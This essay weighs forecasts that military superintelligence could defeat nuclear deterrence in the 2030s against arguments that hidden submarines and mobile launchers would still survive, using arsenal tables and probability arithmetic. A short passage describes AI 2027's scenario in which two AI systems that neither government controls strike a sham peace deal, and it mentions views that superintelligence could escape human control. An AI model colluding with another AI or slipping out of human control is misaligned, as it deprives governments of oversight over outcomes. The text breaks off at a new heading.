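# Forecasting military-relevant superintelligence and its effect on nuclear deterrence in the 2030s

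## What nuclear deterrence depends on and what superintelligence means

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate with nuclear weapons. For about seventy years it has limited what even the strongest states can do to a nuclear-armed rival. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now argue that this limit could fail, because a state whose AI far outclassed human experts at weapons research, intelligence analysis, cyber operations and planning might disarm such a rival before the rival could retaliate. Others think these writers underestimate how well nuclear weapons can be hidden, or how long armed forces take to change.

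The argument focuses on the 2030s because many forecasts of very capable AI fall in or near that decade. The nuclear forces of the 2030s are also largely known already. In *World nuclear forces*, their yearly count for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kristensen and Korda (2026) expect the American Minuteman III missile to stay in service until at least 2050. The missile was once due to retire in the mid-2030s.

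### Deterrence by retaliation

A threat of retaliation deters an enemy only if the weapons needed to carry it out would survive a first strike. If such a strike could destroy a state's whole arsenal, however large, the enemy would have a reason to strike early. Strategists therefore care most about second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. When two powers both have it, a first strike by either would be suicidal. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official for technology and national security, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that second-strike capability is the cornerstone of deterrence.

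Her co-author Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued in the same interview that nuclear weapons make the outcome of a contest between states depend less on wealth and firepower and more on willingness to risk nuclear war. He gave the example of Russia, whose economy is roughly one-fifteenth the size of America's and whose conventional forces are far weaker. Even so, there are firm limits on how hard the United States can press Russia over anything its leaders regard as vital.

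Nuclear deterrence provides only narrow protection. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that the American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Americans had too little at stake to risk a Russian counterstrike. A state with much better AI might therefore win proxy wars around the world while every nuclear arsenal stayed intact. So the claim that AI could change the military balance is separate from the claim that it could take away a rival's ability to retaliate, and is much easier to believe.

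### How the weapons survive

Deterrence depends more on how many warheads would survive an attack than on how many a country owns. Britain, for example, owns about 225, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that about 40 of them are at sea at any time, aboard a single submarine. An enemy planning a surprise attack has to worry about those 40. Putting a second submarine on patrol would double the force available to retaliate, while tripling the number of warheads in storage would add nothing to it.

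Submarines survive by hiding. The ocean is enormous, seawater blocks radar, and modern boats make very little noise. Winter-Levy wrote that one submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. The normal American load, calculated from SIPRI's figures, is 80 to 100 (20 missiles with four or five warheads each), which is still enough to ruin a country.

Silos, the reinforced shafts that hold land-based missiles, cannot be hidden. Korda (2026) recalls in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* that outside analysts revealed China's three new silo fields in 2021. Silos survive because there are many of them and because they are hardened, so a warhead must land very close to destroy one. An attacker has to use at least one warhead on each silo, including any empty ones it cannot distinguish from full ones.

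Mobile launchers are trucks that carry and fire a missile. They move repeatedly and hide between moves in tunnels, under bridges or under camouflage netting. Russia and China rely on them. The United States has none, which Winter-Levy says is because Americans would not accept nuclear weapons on their highways.

Bombers on the ground are the most exposed part of a nuclear force because they use a handful of well-known airfields. They survive by dispersing to other airfields in a crisis or by taking off before the missiles land. Their advantage over missiles is that a government can call them back after launch.

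A disarming attack must be extremely reliable against each launcher. If an attacker destroys each launcher with probability *p*, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all *N* of them is *pᴺ*. The SIPRI tables list 132 Chinese mobile launchers for intercontinental-range missiles. An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one would have only about a 27 per cent chance of destroying them all. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.92 per cent chance against each.

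Two things weaken this reassurance. First, China stores nearly all its warheads separately from their launchers, so a surprise attack could target the storage sites instead; the calculation applies to a crisis in which the forces have already armed and dispersed. Second, launchers are not fully independent of each other, because they share communications, procedures and probably ways of hiding, so one discovery might expose many at once. The case for worrying about superintelligence therefore rests less on steady improvement in *p* than on a breakthrough that works against the whole force together.

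### Three ways to remove a second strike

Lalwani listed three. A state could destroy the rival's forces, stop the launch order from reaching them, or intercept the missiles once they fly.

The first threat to deterrence is a counterforce strike, an attack on an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities, meant to prevent retaliation. A perfect one, which strategists call a "splendid first strike", requires knowing where every submarine and mobile launcher is at the same moment. The second is an attack on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack and carry launch orders. An attacker could jam or hack these systems, or launch a "decapitation" strike to kill the leaders who would give the launch order. The third is missile defence.

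These can be combined, so none has to be perfect alone. A defence that would fail against 300 missiles might stop the ten that survived a counterforce strike. The blogger pimpale adds, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, that deterrence also requires the victim's leaders to be willing to retaliate and the retaliation to hurt the attacker in a way the attacker cares about. An attacker that could protect its whole population in deep shelters would weaken deterrence without destroying or intercepting any missiles.

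### Stability, warning and cost

Strategic stability means that no side gains by striking first in a crisis (crisis stability) or by racing to build more forces (arms-race stability).

Missiles with several independently aimed warheads are the standard example of a weapon that weakens crisis stability. According to Kristensen and Korda, one such missile can destroy the missiles in up to ten silos. Leaders on both sides know this, so both feel pressure to fire first, before they lose their best weapons, even if neither wants a war.

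One answer is launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons when sensors report an attack, before it lands. Russia and the United States have kept missiles on high alert for decades so that they can do this, and China appears to be following. Korda relays the Pentagon's assessment that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Such a missile flies for about half an hour, which leaves some time to decide. To guard against false alarms, the American and Russian systems use two independent kinds of sensor, typically satellites and radar, to confirm an attack. Relying on launch on warning to protect silos also makes the sensors and communications a weak point, because if they fail, the missiles may be destroyed before they can be launched.

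Missile defence is the simplest example of an arms race. One side builds interceptors, the other adds warheads to overwhelm them, and both end up poorer and no safer. Who gives up first depends partly on the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends. Suppose, hypothetically, that an extra warhead costs $10 million and the interceptors needed to stop it cost $30 million. The defender then spends three dollars for every one of the attacker's and will lose a long race against an equally rich opponent. The same calculation applies to sensors and decoys. Better AI could shift the ratio in either side's favour, since both can use it to redesign their equipment.

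### The forces in 2026

The table gives Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. "Stockpile" excludes retired warheads. "Deployed" warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The remaining columns divide the stockpile by the kind of weapon that would carry the warheads.

| State | Stockpile | Deployed | Land-based missiles | Submarines | Aircraft | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
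| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 800 warheads for 400 missiles in silos | 1,895 for 14 submarines | 805 for 65 bombers | 200 shorter-range bombs |
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 1,092 for 324 missiles in silos and on trucks | 928 for 13 submarines | 586 for 60 bombers | 1,794 shorter-range weapons |
| China | 620 | about 34 | 509 for 775 launchers, silos and trucks | 72 for 6 submarines | 20 for 20 bombers | 19 in storage |
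| France | 290 | 280 | none | 240 for 4 submarines | 50 for 50 fighters | none |
| Britain | 225 | 120 | none | 120 for 4 submarines | none | 105 in storage |

*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a Federation of American Scientists page that has since been updated, gives the same stockpiles. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the same people lead both counts. The Chinese row is the least certain of the five. Many of China's launchers have no nuclear warhead assigned to them, and the figure of 34 deployed warheads is partly inferred from what American officials have said in private.

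The same technical breakthrough would affect these states very differently. A reliable way to track submarines would put all of Britain's deployed force and more than four-fifths of France's stockpile at risk, but only about an eighth of China's. China would be more threatened by a system that could track the trucks that carry its missiles.

No treaty now caps any of these forces. New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It held each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, according to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*, and to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. Its data exchanges also gave outside analysts official numbers to check their estimates against.

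Both countries could quickly deploy more warheads without making new ones. The Washington Times (2026) reports that both could put more warheads on each existing missile and that the United States could also return empty launchers to service. By SIPRI's figures, the United States has about 1,300 stored warheads for its land- and sea-based missiles. On 19 November 2026, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin agreed in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no limits.

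### China's arsenal to 2035

The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Its 2022 report also projected about 1,500 by 2035, which later editions omit. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) write in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that these projections seem to assume China will keep adding warheads at the rate it did between 2019 and 2023. They consider that growth feasible, but say it depends on how many silos China fills, how many warheads each missile carries, and how much plutonium it can make.

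SIPRI's estimate of China's arsenal rose by only 20 warheads during 2025, a much slower pace than before. At that rate China would have about 800 warheads by the start of 2035. To pass 1,000 by the end of 2030, it would have to add about 76 a year. Kristensen and colleagues judge that China's existing stocks of fissile material could support roughly 1,000 warheads, and that growth far beyond this would need new production, perhaps from two reactors at Xiapu that China insists are civilian.

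Past forecasts of China's arsenal have been both too high and too low. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020, when the Pentagon's count was in the low 200s. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, argues that more recent reports have underestimated the arsenal and quotes a former head of US Strategic Command, who said in 2025 that China had outpaced every earlier estimate. A range of 800 to 1,500 warheads in 2035 therefore seems fair, though reaching the top of it would require reactors that may not yet be running. Even 1,500 warheads would be less than half the present American stockpile, although Trump said after Shenzhen that China would catch the United States "within 10 years" (Hindustan Times, *Trump says China is building nuclear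 weapons 'hot and heavy'*).

China's reasons for expanding its nuclear arsenal matter for any forecast that includes AI. Xi began the expansion so that enough weapons would survive a first strike, according to a New York Times report summarised in the Bulgarian article *Страх в Китай* ("Fear in China"). Drawing on Chinese sources, *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) finds that the size of the force has followed leaders' judgments about their main adversary since the 1960s. If that's right, a projection that ignores American technology leaves out one of the factors that determine the arsenal's size.

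### What superintelligence means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches humans at most cognitive work, but there is no agreed threshold. OpenAI's charter, which Goldstein and Salib quote, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Other definitions are less demanding or use different criteria, and two forecasts of "AGI" can differ by years for that reason alone.

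Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. Military-relevant superintelligence is AI that exceeds the best human experts at the cognitive work on which military power depends, namely weapons research, intelligence analysis, cyber operations and planning. It could arrive earlier than general superintelligence because it requires a narrower range of abilities. A system that excelled at cyberattack but was mediocre at the other tasks would not meet the definition. The definition covers only cognitive work, so a state could have such AI and still lack the sensors, drones or interceptors it had designed.

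A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let one actor impose its will on all others, including nuclear-armed states. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in *Superintelligence* (2014). In pimpale's summary of Bostrom, the holder could set up a "singleton", a permanent world order with one decision-making body at the top. Bostrom separated having the advantage from being willing to use it, whereas pimpale would count only advantages that the holder might plausibly use. The early Cold War suggests why the difference matters. The United States could then have attacked the Soviet Union with little fear of nuclear retaliation, and some of its officers urged it to, but Eisenhower recoiled from the expected deaths.

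Forecasters usually predict when AI will pass some test of general ability or automate research, and rarely when it will cross the military threshold. Estimating the military date means combining those predictions with the time needed to turn research into fielded weapons, the odds that such weapons could find hidden forces or block retaliation, and the behaviour of governments in the meantime. These factors also affect each other. A very fast advance in AI would leave a rival less time to find countermeasures, but also leave the leader less time to build anything.

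Analysts hold four main positions on how superintelligence would affect nuclear deterrence. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lead would be decisive, because superintelligent AI could locate an adversary's nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with swarms of tiny drones. Lalwani and Winter-Levy think deterrence would probably survive, because the attacker must find all the weapons at once while the defender keeps adding decoys and jamming. Proponents of mutual assured AI malfunction, a proposed regime in which states sabotage any rival's bid for sole possession of superintelligence, think the danger comes earlier, in the years when a frightened government might wreck or bomb a competitor's AI projects. Sceptics of rapid military change think even a large lead in AI would reach the battlefield slowly, because experiments, factories and training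 take years however clever the designer is.

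## The case that a lead in superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence

People who expect a lead in superintelligence to be decisive base their argument mainly on speed. New military technology usually spreads over decades, which gives rivals time to copy it or find a countermeasure. If AI did the research, the side that had it might make decades of progress before the other side could respond to the first advance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine. Its holders expect AI that does AI research to widen the leader's lead until nobody can catch up, and then to design weapons that neutralise every rival cheaply. They also assume that the leader stays in control of its own AI.

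### Decades of research in a few years

In *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner asks readers to imagine the military progress of the twentieth century happening in less than ten years. An army would go from horses and rifles to tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and to stealth and precision weapons soon after that. Fitting a century of progress into a decade is a tenfold speed-up, so a lead of two or three years would be worth 20 or 30 years of technology.

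Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War as his model for the effect of a gap that size. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks. But the coalition's equipment was 20 to 30 years ahead, with guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Because none of this technology was mysterious, he concludes that a decisive advantage doesn't require godlike inventions.

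This is better evidence about conventional war than about deterrence, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the coalition could win even though much of the Iraqi army escaped. Aschenbrenner also cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies stopped about 99 per cent of some 300 drones and missiles. More than half were drones, which are much slower and easier to shoot down than ballistic missiles. Even at that rate, three out of 300 nuclear missiles would get through.

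The argument also depends heavily on the tenfold speed-up. If AI only tripled the pace of military research, a two-year lead would equal six years of research at the ordinary pace. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union did and never turned that lead into control over it, although reluctance was as much a reason as inability.

Aschenbrenner argues that robot factories could join the sensors and tiny drones described earlier in countering nuclear forces, by building thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. He also raises the possibility of inventions that nobody can yet describe, such as a way to deactivate nuclear weapons remotely. He thinks a lead of only months might be decisive if AI improved itself fast enough. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much practical obstacles would slow progress.

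Nobody can grade these military claims yet, but *Situational Awareness A Two Year Scorecard* (2026), an Effective Altruism Forum post, grades the essay's major predictions. Three are on track, two are open, two are too early to call, and one is clearly wrong. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade. According to the post, this error matters for the essay's core geopolitical argument. If anyone can download a model that is close to the best, a rival may be months behind instead of years.

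### Superweapons and a robot arms race

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) separate two degrees of advantage that Aschenbrenner does not distinguish. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue rivals whose nuclear deterrents still worked, for instance with a cyberweapon that wrecked a country's infrastructure all at once. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance itself. It might come from a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can't hide, AI that pinpoints every mobile launcher, or a missile defence that no retaliation can penetrate. The paper also describes a "fog of war machine" that would hide a state's intentions behind elaborate deceptions, and it allows for weapons nobody has thought of.

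They say these weapons "may" or "might" appear and give no dates, so nothing that has happened since 2025 confirms or refutes the list. They are more confident about the source of the weapons, arguing that superintelligence would speed up all later military innovation. A state that alone possessed it, they say, might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. The comparison supports their case less than it seems to, because Cortés owed his victory at least as much to politics as to technology. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how superintelligence might arrive, notes in a footnote that he razed the Aztec capital with mostly native armies after allying with rival cities.

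*AI 2027* also describes the weapons race. In August 2027 American officials begin to worry that a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent blind and defenceless. During 2028 the United States and China open special economic zones where governments waive the usual rules and AI plans the factories. In one of the scenario's two endings, the zones produce a million robots a month by the end of that year, and most of the new capacity goes into building more. The proposed weapons include a few thousand undersea drones that would find enemy submarines, tail them and attack in unison. By 2029 both countries have new interceptors and new missiles that are harder to intercept.

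Nobody in the scenario carries out a disarming strike. In the ending with the million robots, the two countries sign a peace deal that turns out to be a bargain between two AI systems that neither government controls. In the other ending, the American president chooses to crush China militarily or to bring it down from within "without firing a shot", and an appendix says the American AI could orchestrate a bloodless coup in China. China's deterrent fails in that ending because its government falls, although its missiles survive.

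Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary of the scenario by one of its co-authors, put the intelligence explosion (rapid progress driven by AI doing AI research) in mid-2027 and superintelligence in early 2028. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the forecasting group's review of its own scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. If the whole timetable from spring 2025 ran at that pace, superintelligence would arrive around the middle of 2029 and the arms build-up would take place in roughly 2029–2032. This estimate is crude because the scenario depends on progress accelerating.

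The forecasters have since moved their dates earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the group's timelines slightly more.

### Cost as the barrier

A more concrete version of the case requires much less capable AI. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026), a blogger and fellow of the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that disarming strikes have been physically possible but too expensive. His longer treatment, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, is set between 2032 and 2038. It assumes AI that does most programming and nearly all low-expertise office work but need not be superintelligent.

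On his account, an attacker has to meet six requirements at once. It must keep the victim from launching on warning, destroy the submarines, destroy the mobile launchers, destroy the silos, intercept whatever survives, and overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Each would take a very expensive programme, and no state has been able to afford them all.

He then asks whether AI could do the brainwork that makes such programmes expensive. Software is the easy part, and for the rest he relies on evidence that AI has improved at similar rates across many fields, and on a 2021 index by the computer scientist Edward Felten and co-authors that puts aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI, about level with real estate. The index is weak support because it measures how far an industry's work overlaps with what AI can do, not how much cheaper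 the product would become.

The accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, are more useful. Pimpale reports that research and development take 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and that sales and administration, including legal and compliance work, take 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent is the cost of revenues, which combines welding, assembly and materials with office-based engineering. Since each company's shares must total about 100 per cent, one company spends roughly 28 per cent on research and development, 21 per cent on sales and administration, and 51 per cent on the cost of revenues, while the other's shares are roughly 48, 21 and 31 per cent.

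Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. If AI did all the research and administration at two rocket companies for free but didn't reduce the cost of revenues, total costs would fall to 51 per cent of their present level at the first company and 31 per cent at the second, making rockets two to three times cheaper. A tenfold reduction would also require the cost of revenues to fall by four-fifths at the first company and two-thirds at the second.

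He replies that bought-in components also contain a lot of brainwork. A star tracker, the device a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for research and testing. He expects even larger savings on defence equipment, because it involves more paperwork and every engineer needs a security clearance, whereas an AI system would need clearing only once.

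But the star tracker is expensive partly because its makers sell so few that each buyer pays a large share of the research costs. A government that ordered 100,000 interceptors would pay little for research per interceptor even if human engineers did it, so free research would lower the price of each one only slightly. Most of the bill would be for materials, factories and launches. Pimpale's savings therefore look most plausible for small runs of specialised equipment, and least certain for the biggest project on his list.

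### The exchange ratio

In Pimpale's example, a rival can add a missile for $1 million, and the interceptor needed to stop it costs the leader $10 million. Missile defence is then hopeless, because the leader must spend ten times as much as the rival. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, the leader spends only a tenth as much as the rival, and the rival can't keep up.

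That is a hundredfold cut in costs for only one side. If the leader's interceptor costs fall by a factor of *L* and the rival's missile costs fall by a factor of *R*, the leader spends 10 × *R*/*L* dollars for each dollar the rival spends, and breaks even only when *L* is ten times *R*.

| What AI does to costs | Interceptor | Missile | Leader's spending per rival dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10 million | $1 million | $10 |
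| Halves the leader's | $5 million | $1 million | $5 |
| Halves both sides' | $5 million | $500,000 | $10 |
| Cuts the leader's tenfold | $1 million | $1 million | $1 |
| Cuts the leader's tenfold, halves the rival's | $1 million | $500,000 | $2 |
| Cuts the leader's a hundredfold | $100,000 | $1 million | $0.10 |
| Cuts the leader's a hundredfold, the rival's tenfold | $100,000 | $100,000 | $1 |

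If the leader's costs halved, it would still have to spend five times as much as its rival. The tenfold cut that Pimpale forecasts for military hardware in general would only bring its spending level with its rival's. On the launch companies' accounts, a hundredfold cut would require the cost of materials and assembly to fall by about 97 per cent as well. The table also understates the leader's costs, because it assumes that one interceptor reliably stops one missile.

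How much *L* and *R* can differ depends on the length of the lead. Pimpale puts the present American lead over China at about seven months and thinks it could easily reverse. If AI halved hardware costs every year in both countries and one ran seven months behind, the leader's costs would be only a third lower than its rival's. A tenfold cost advantage would require a lead of about three years and four months. That is much longer than his estimate of the present lead, but he expects the gap to widen as governments restrict leaks between laboratories and better AI speeds up AI research.

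If hardware became cheap enough, the leader in AI would start several huge projects at once. Radar and laser satellites would look for submarines, underwater drones would follow the ones they found, and tens of thousands of interceptors (100,000 in the longer version) would wait in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads. Drawing on work by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, Pimpale estimates that a strike could then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. He thinks governments already accept tolls of that size when they start wars. He expects this to take two to five years once the AI lead is big enough.

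### Winning without a first strike

The leading country might never need to fire. Pimpale notes that if it built these systems openly, its rival might see that it had no chance and capitulate. Aschenbrenner hopes for something similar. Once it is clear that the United States will win, he wants it to offer China a deal in which China accepts American rules on AI in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and an American promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

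A leader might also simply grow until its rivals no longer mattered. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a self-described speculative essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, works through this possibility. When two economies grow at the same constant rate, their relative size never changes. But if AI and robots can do all the work, output can buy more labour, which produces more output, and larger economies may grow faster. Forethought models this with

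*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is output at the start, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. As the denominator approaches zero, output shoots upwards, and this happens sooner for the larger economy. Take two blocs that don't trade with each other and start with 60 and 40 per cent of world output. When the larger has covered 90 per cent of the time to that limit, it has about 86 per cent of the total. At 99 per cent of the time, it has 98 per cent. Real growth would run into physical limits first, and Forethought notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much at all.

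The leader has to begin with more than half of world output, because otherwise everyone else could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter, though it and its allies together already have more than half. Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a comparable rise would take the American share to about 70 per cent.

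Forethought has the most trouble answering the objection that a laggard can buy, steal or take apart what the leader had to invent. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by helping, say, German firms build robots in Germany. Preventing this would take a large, determined government effort that would cost American companies sales. A RAND report on the same question contrasts the view that rivals will always catch up, whether quickly or slowly, with the view that AGI could let a leader entrench itself permanently. It observes that the debate often rests on competing intuitions.

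Forethought's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* deliberately sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, one commenter argues that even a small nation could outgrow everyone given a head start of years, or perhaps months, provided that nobody attacks it and perhaps that nobody blockades it. But a small nation that was visibly about to dominate the world could hardly count on being left alone.

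The leader could use its economic weight to gain political control over its rival through small demands. Backed by overwhelming conventional forces, it might ask the rival to give up a disputed reef, then to abandon a client government, then to open its ports, then to admit inspectors to its data centres. None of these demands is worth a nuclear war, so a threat to start one over any of them would be hard to believe. After enough concessions, the rival would have little left to protect. This would be a gradual use of what Hendrycks and colleagues call subnuclear dominance, and it would not require the leader to find the rival's submarines.

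However, a rival that expects further demands may fight over an early one. Gradual pressure is also least effective for the largest demands. An order to dismantle the rival's AI programme or nuclear arsenal would plainly threaten its survival, which is when its nuclear threats are most credible. Gradual pressure could therefore win substantial concessions, but probably not the largest ones unless the leader could also block retaliation.

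A very rich state might be able to afford missile defence even if interceptors cost more than the missiles they stop. A leader with 70 per cent of world output, facing a rival with 10 per cent, could spend seven dollars for each of the rival's without devoting a larger share of its income to defence. This argument has limits, though. America's economy is already about fifteen times the size of Russia's, so even at ten dollars to one it could in principle have built enough interceptors by now to counter Russia's missiles. It hasn't, either because Washington never wanted to pay for them or because Pimpale's illustrative prices understate what interceptors cost relative to missiles.

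### What each step depends on

Very little of Pimpale's version relies on unknown physics. The exceptions are remote deactivation of warheads, weapons nobody has thought of yet, and possibly finding submarines anywhere in the ocean. By his own account, the laser satellites would need clear weather and reach only about 200 metres down, and radar detects a submarine's wake only in certain conditions.

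It's hard to know how much weight to give future discoveries. Pimpale expects early superintelligence to develop technologies we can already foresee before any others, and he notes that H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Ernest Rutherford, a leading physicist, dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, the day before Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction. Rutherford's error is a reason not to rule out surprising discoveries, but nobody can base a forecast on them.

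Building radar satellites, large numbers of interceptors, and warheads accurate enough to destroy silos takes money, factories and time. AI can reduce all three, but only up to a point, because someone still has to run the experiments. Pimpale accepts this limit. If physical tests take up a fifth of a programme's schedule, even infinitely fast thinking makes the programme only five times faster.

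The leader also has to keep control of the AI that does all this. According to Amadori and colleagues, this is where people who expect a lead to bring dominance disagree with those who expect superintelligence to escape human control altogether. If the second group is right, the state that wins the race gains nothing from its lead, as happens to both governments in the sham peace of *AI 2027*.

The largest assumption is that the rival doesn't adapt. Its missiles still cost $1 million, it fails to copy the leader's technology, and it doesn't change how it operates its forces. Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind, because most mobile launchers are then in their garrisons and only a few submarines are at sea. But the attacker would first have to spend years deploying large numbers of satellites and interceptors. A government that saw this could disperse its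 launchers and send more submarines on patrol, which would make a surprise attack harder. He suggests disguising some of the weapons, for example as data centres in space, but the disguise would have to fool foreign intelligence services for as long as the build-up lasted.

Building openly avoids the need for secrecy but gives the rival the same years to prepare. Pimpale concedes that preserving the ability to retaliate tends to be much easier than defending against retaliation, but he argues that the side with better AI would overcome each new countermeasure faster than the other side could invent the next. Whether it could depends on how much harder it is to defeat a countermeasure than to create one. If the rival needs one year to field a new kind of decoy and the leader would need four years to defeat it at today's pace, AI would have to make the leader more than four times faster to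 put it ahead. A threefold speedup would leave it permanently behind. If AI also sped up the rival's work, the leader would need a correspondingly larger speedup.

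## The case that nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence

People who expect deterrence to survive think an attacker would have to destroy, disable or intercept nearly all of its rival's nuclear forces, while the rival would only have to keep a few weapons usable. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy made this argument in a *Foreign Affairs* article, "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?", and applied it to each type of nuclear force in an interview that 80,000 Hours published in March 2026. They conclude that a state with much better AI than its nuclear-armed rivals would probably still have to fear retaliation, and therefore respect those rivals' most important interests.

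### One survivor is enough

A disarming strike has to work against every kind of nuclear force at once. An attacker that sank the submarines a day before striking the mobile launchers would suffer retaliation from the launchers in between. So a very effective method against one kind of weapon gains the attacker little without equally good methods against the rest. Winter-Levy thinks that if even one submarine escaped, the attacker would probably be denied any meaningful victory.

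An attacker that finds a launcher still has to destroy it. Michael Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the launcher's position has to be sent to a weapon, which then has to reach the launcher, and the launcher may have moved by then. Horowitz is a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon until 2024.

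The defender can make all this harder without matching the attacker's AI. Lalwani suggests netting over roads and dummy vehicles that drive around like real launchers. Winter-Levy adds faster trucks and, at sea, loudspeakers that play recordings of a submarine. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and 300 dummies, and the attacker can't tell them apart. The attacker then needs weapons for 400 targets instead of 100. Better AI would make the attacker's sensors harder to fool, however.

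Nobody could rehearse the full attack either. A trial run against a rival's real launch network might look like the start of a war, so the attacker would have to test its malware on a copy. Winter-Levy observes that the copy would be only as good as the attacker's knowledge of a closely guarded network. Superintelligent AI could build better copies, but it would still have to guess at whatever the rival had hidden.

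An attacker could test some parts of the plan in peacetime. If its AI produced a location for every enemy submarine, officials could check whether each one returned to port when the system predicted. Months of correct predictions would be good evidence that the tracking worked, but weaker evidence that it would work in a war, when the rival might use decoys, jammers and patrol areas that it had kept in reserve.

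### The arithmetic of twelve submarines

The table applies the earlier calculation for Chinese mobile launchers to a fleet of 12 submarines, one fewer than Russia has. It again assumes that the attacker's chance of finding and destroying each submarine is independent of what happens to the others.

| Chance of destroying each submarine | Chance of destroying all 12 | Chance that at least one survives |
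|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28% | 72% |
| 95% | 54% | 46% |
| 99% | 89% | 11% |
| 99.92% | 99% | 1% |

An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each submarine would face nearly even odds of retaliation from at least one. To be 99 per cent sure of destroying the whole fleet, it would need about a 99.9 per cent chance against each. It would also have to destroy mobile launchers and silos. If separate campaigns against submarines, launchers and silos each had a 99 per cent chance of complete success, the chance of all three succeeding would be about 97 per cent.

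A serious weakness in the all-targets argument is that it assumes the attacker's chances of destroying each submarine are independent, which a shared sensor breakthrough would make false. For example, a new satellite sensor might have a 95 per cent chance of working, and reveal every submarine if it worked and none if it didn't. The attacker would still have a 95 per cent chance of destroying any particular submarine, but its chance of destroying all 12 would rise from 54 to 95 per cent.

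The breakthrough also changes how many submarines survive a failed attack. On average, 0.6 survive in both cases. When their fates are independent, the attacker most often fails by missing exactly one, which happens in about 34 per cent of all attacks. With the shared sensor, failure leaves all 12 at sea, with around 1,000 warheads if they carry as many as American submarines normally do.

The attacker therefore faces one large risk instead of 12 small ones, because a rival that secretly learned to defeat the sensor would protect its whole fleet at once. To be 99 per cent sure of success, the attacker must be at least that sure that the sensor works and that the rival hasn't learned to defeat it.

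### Why AI might help the side that hides

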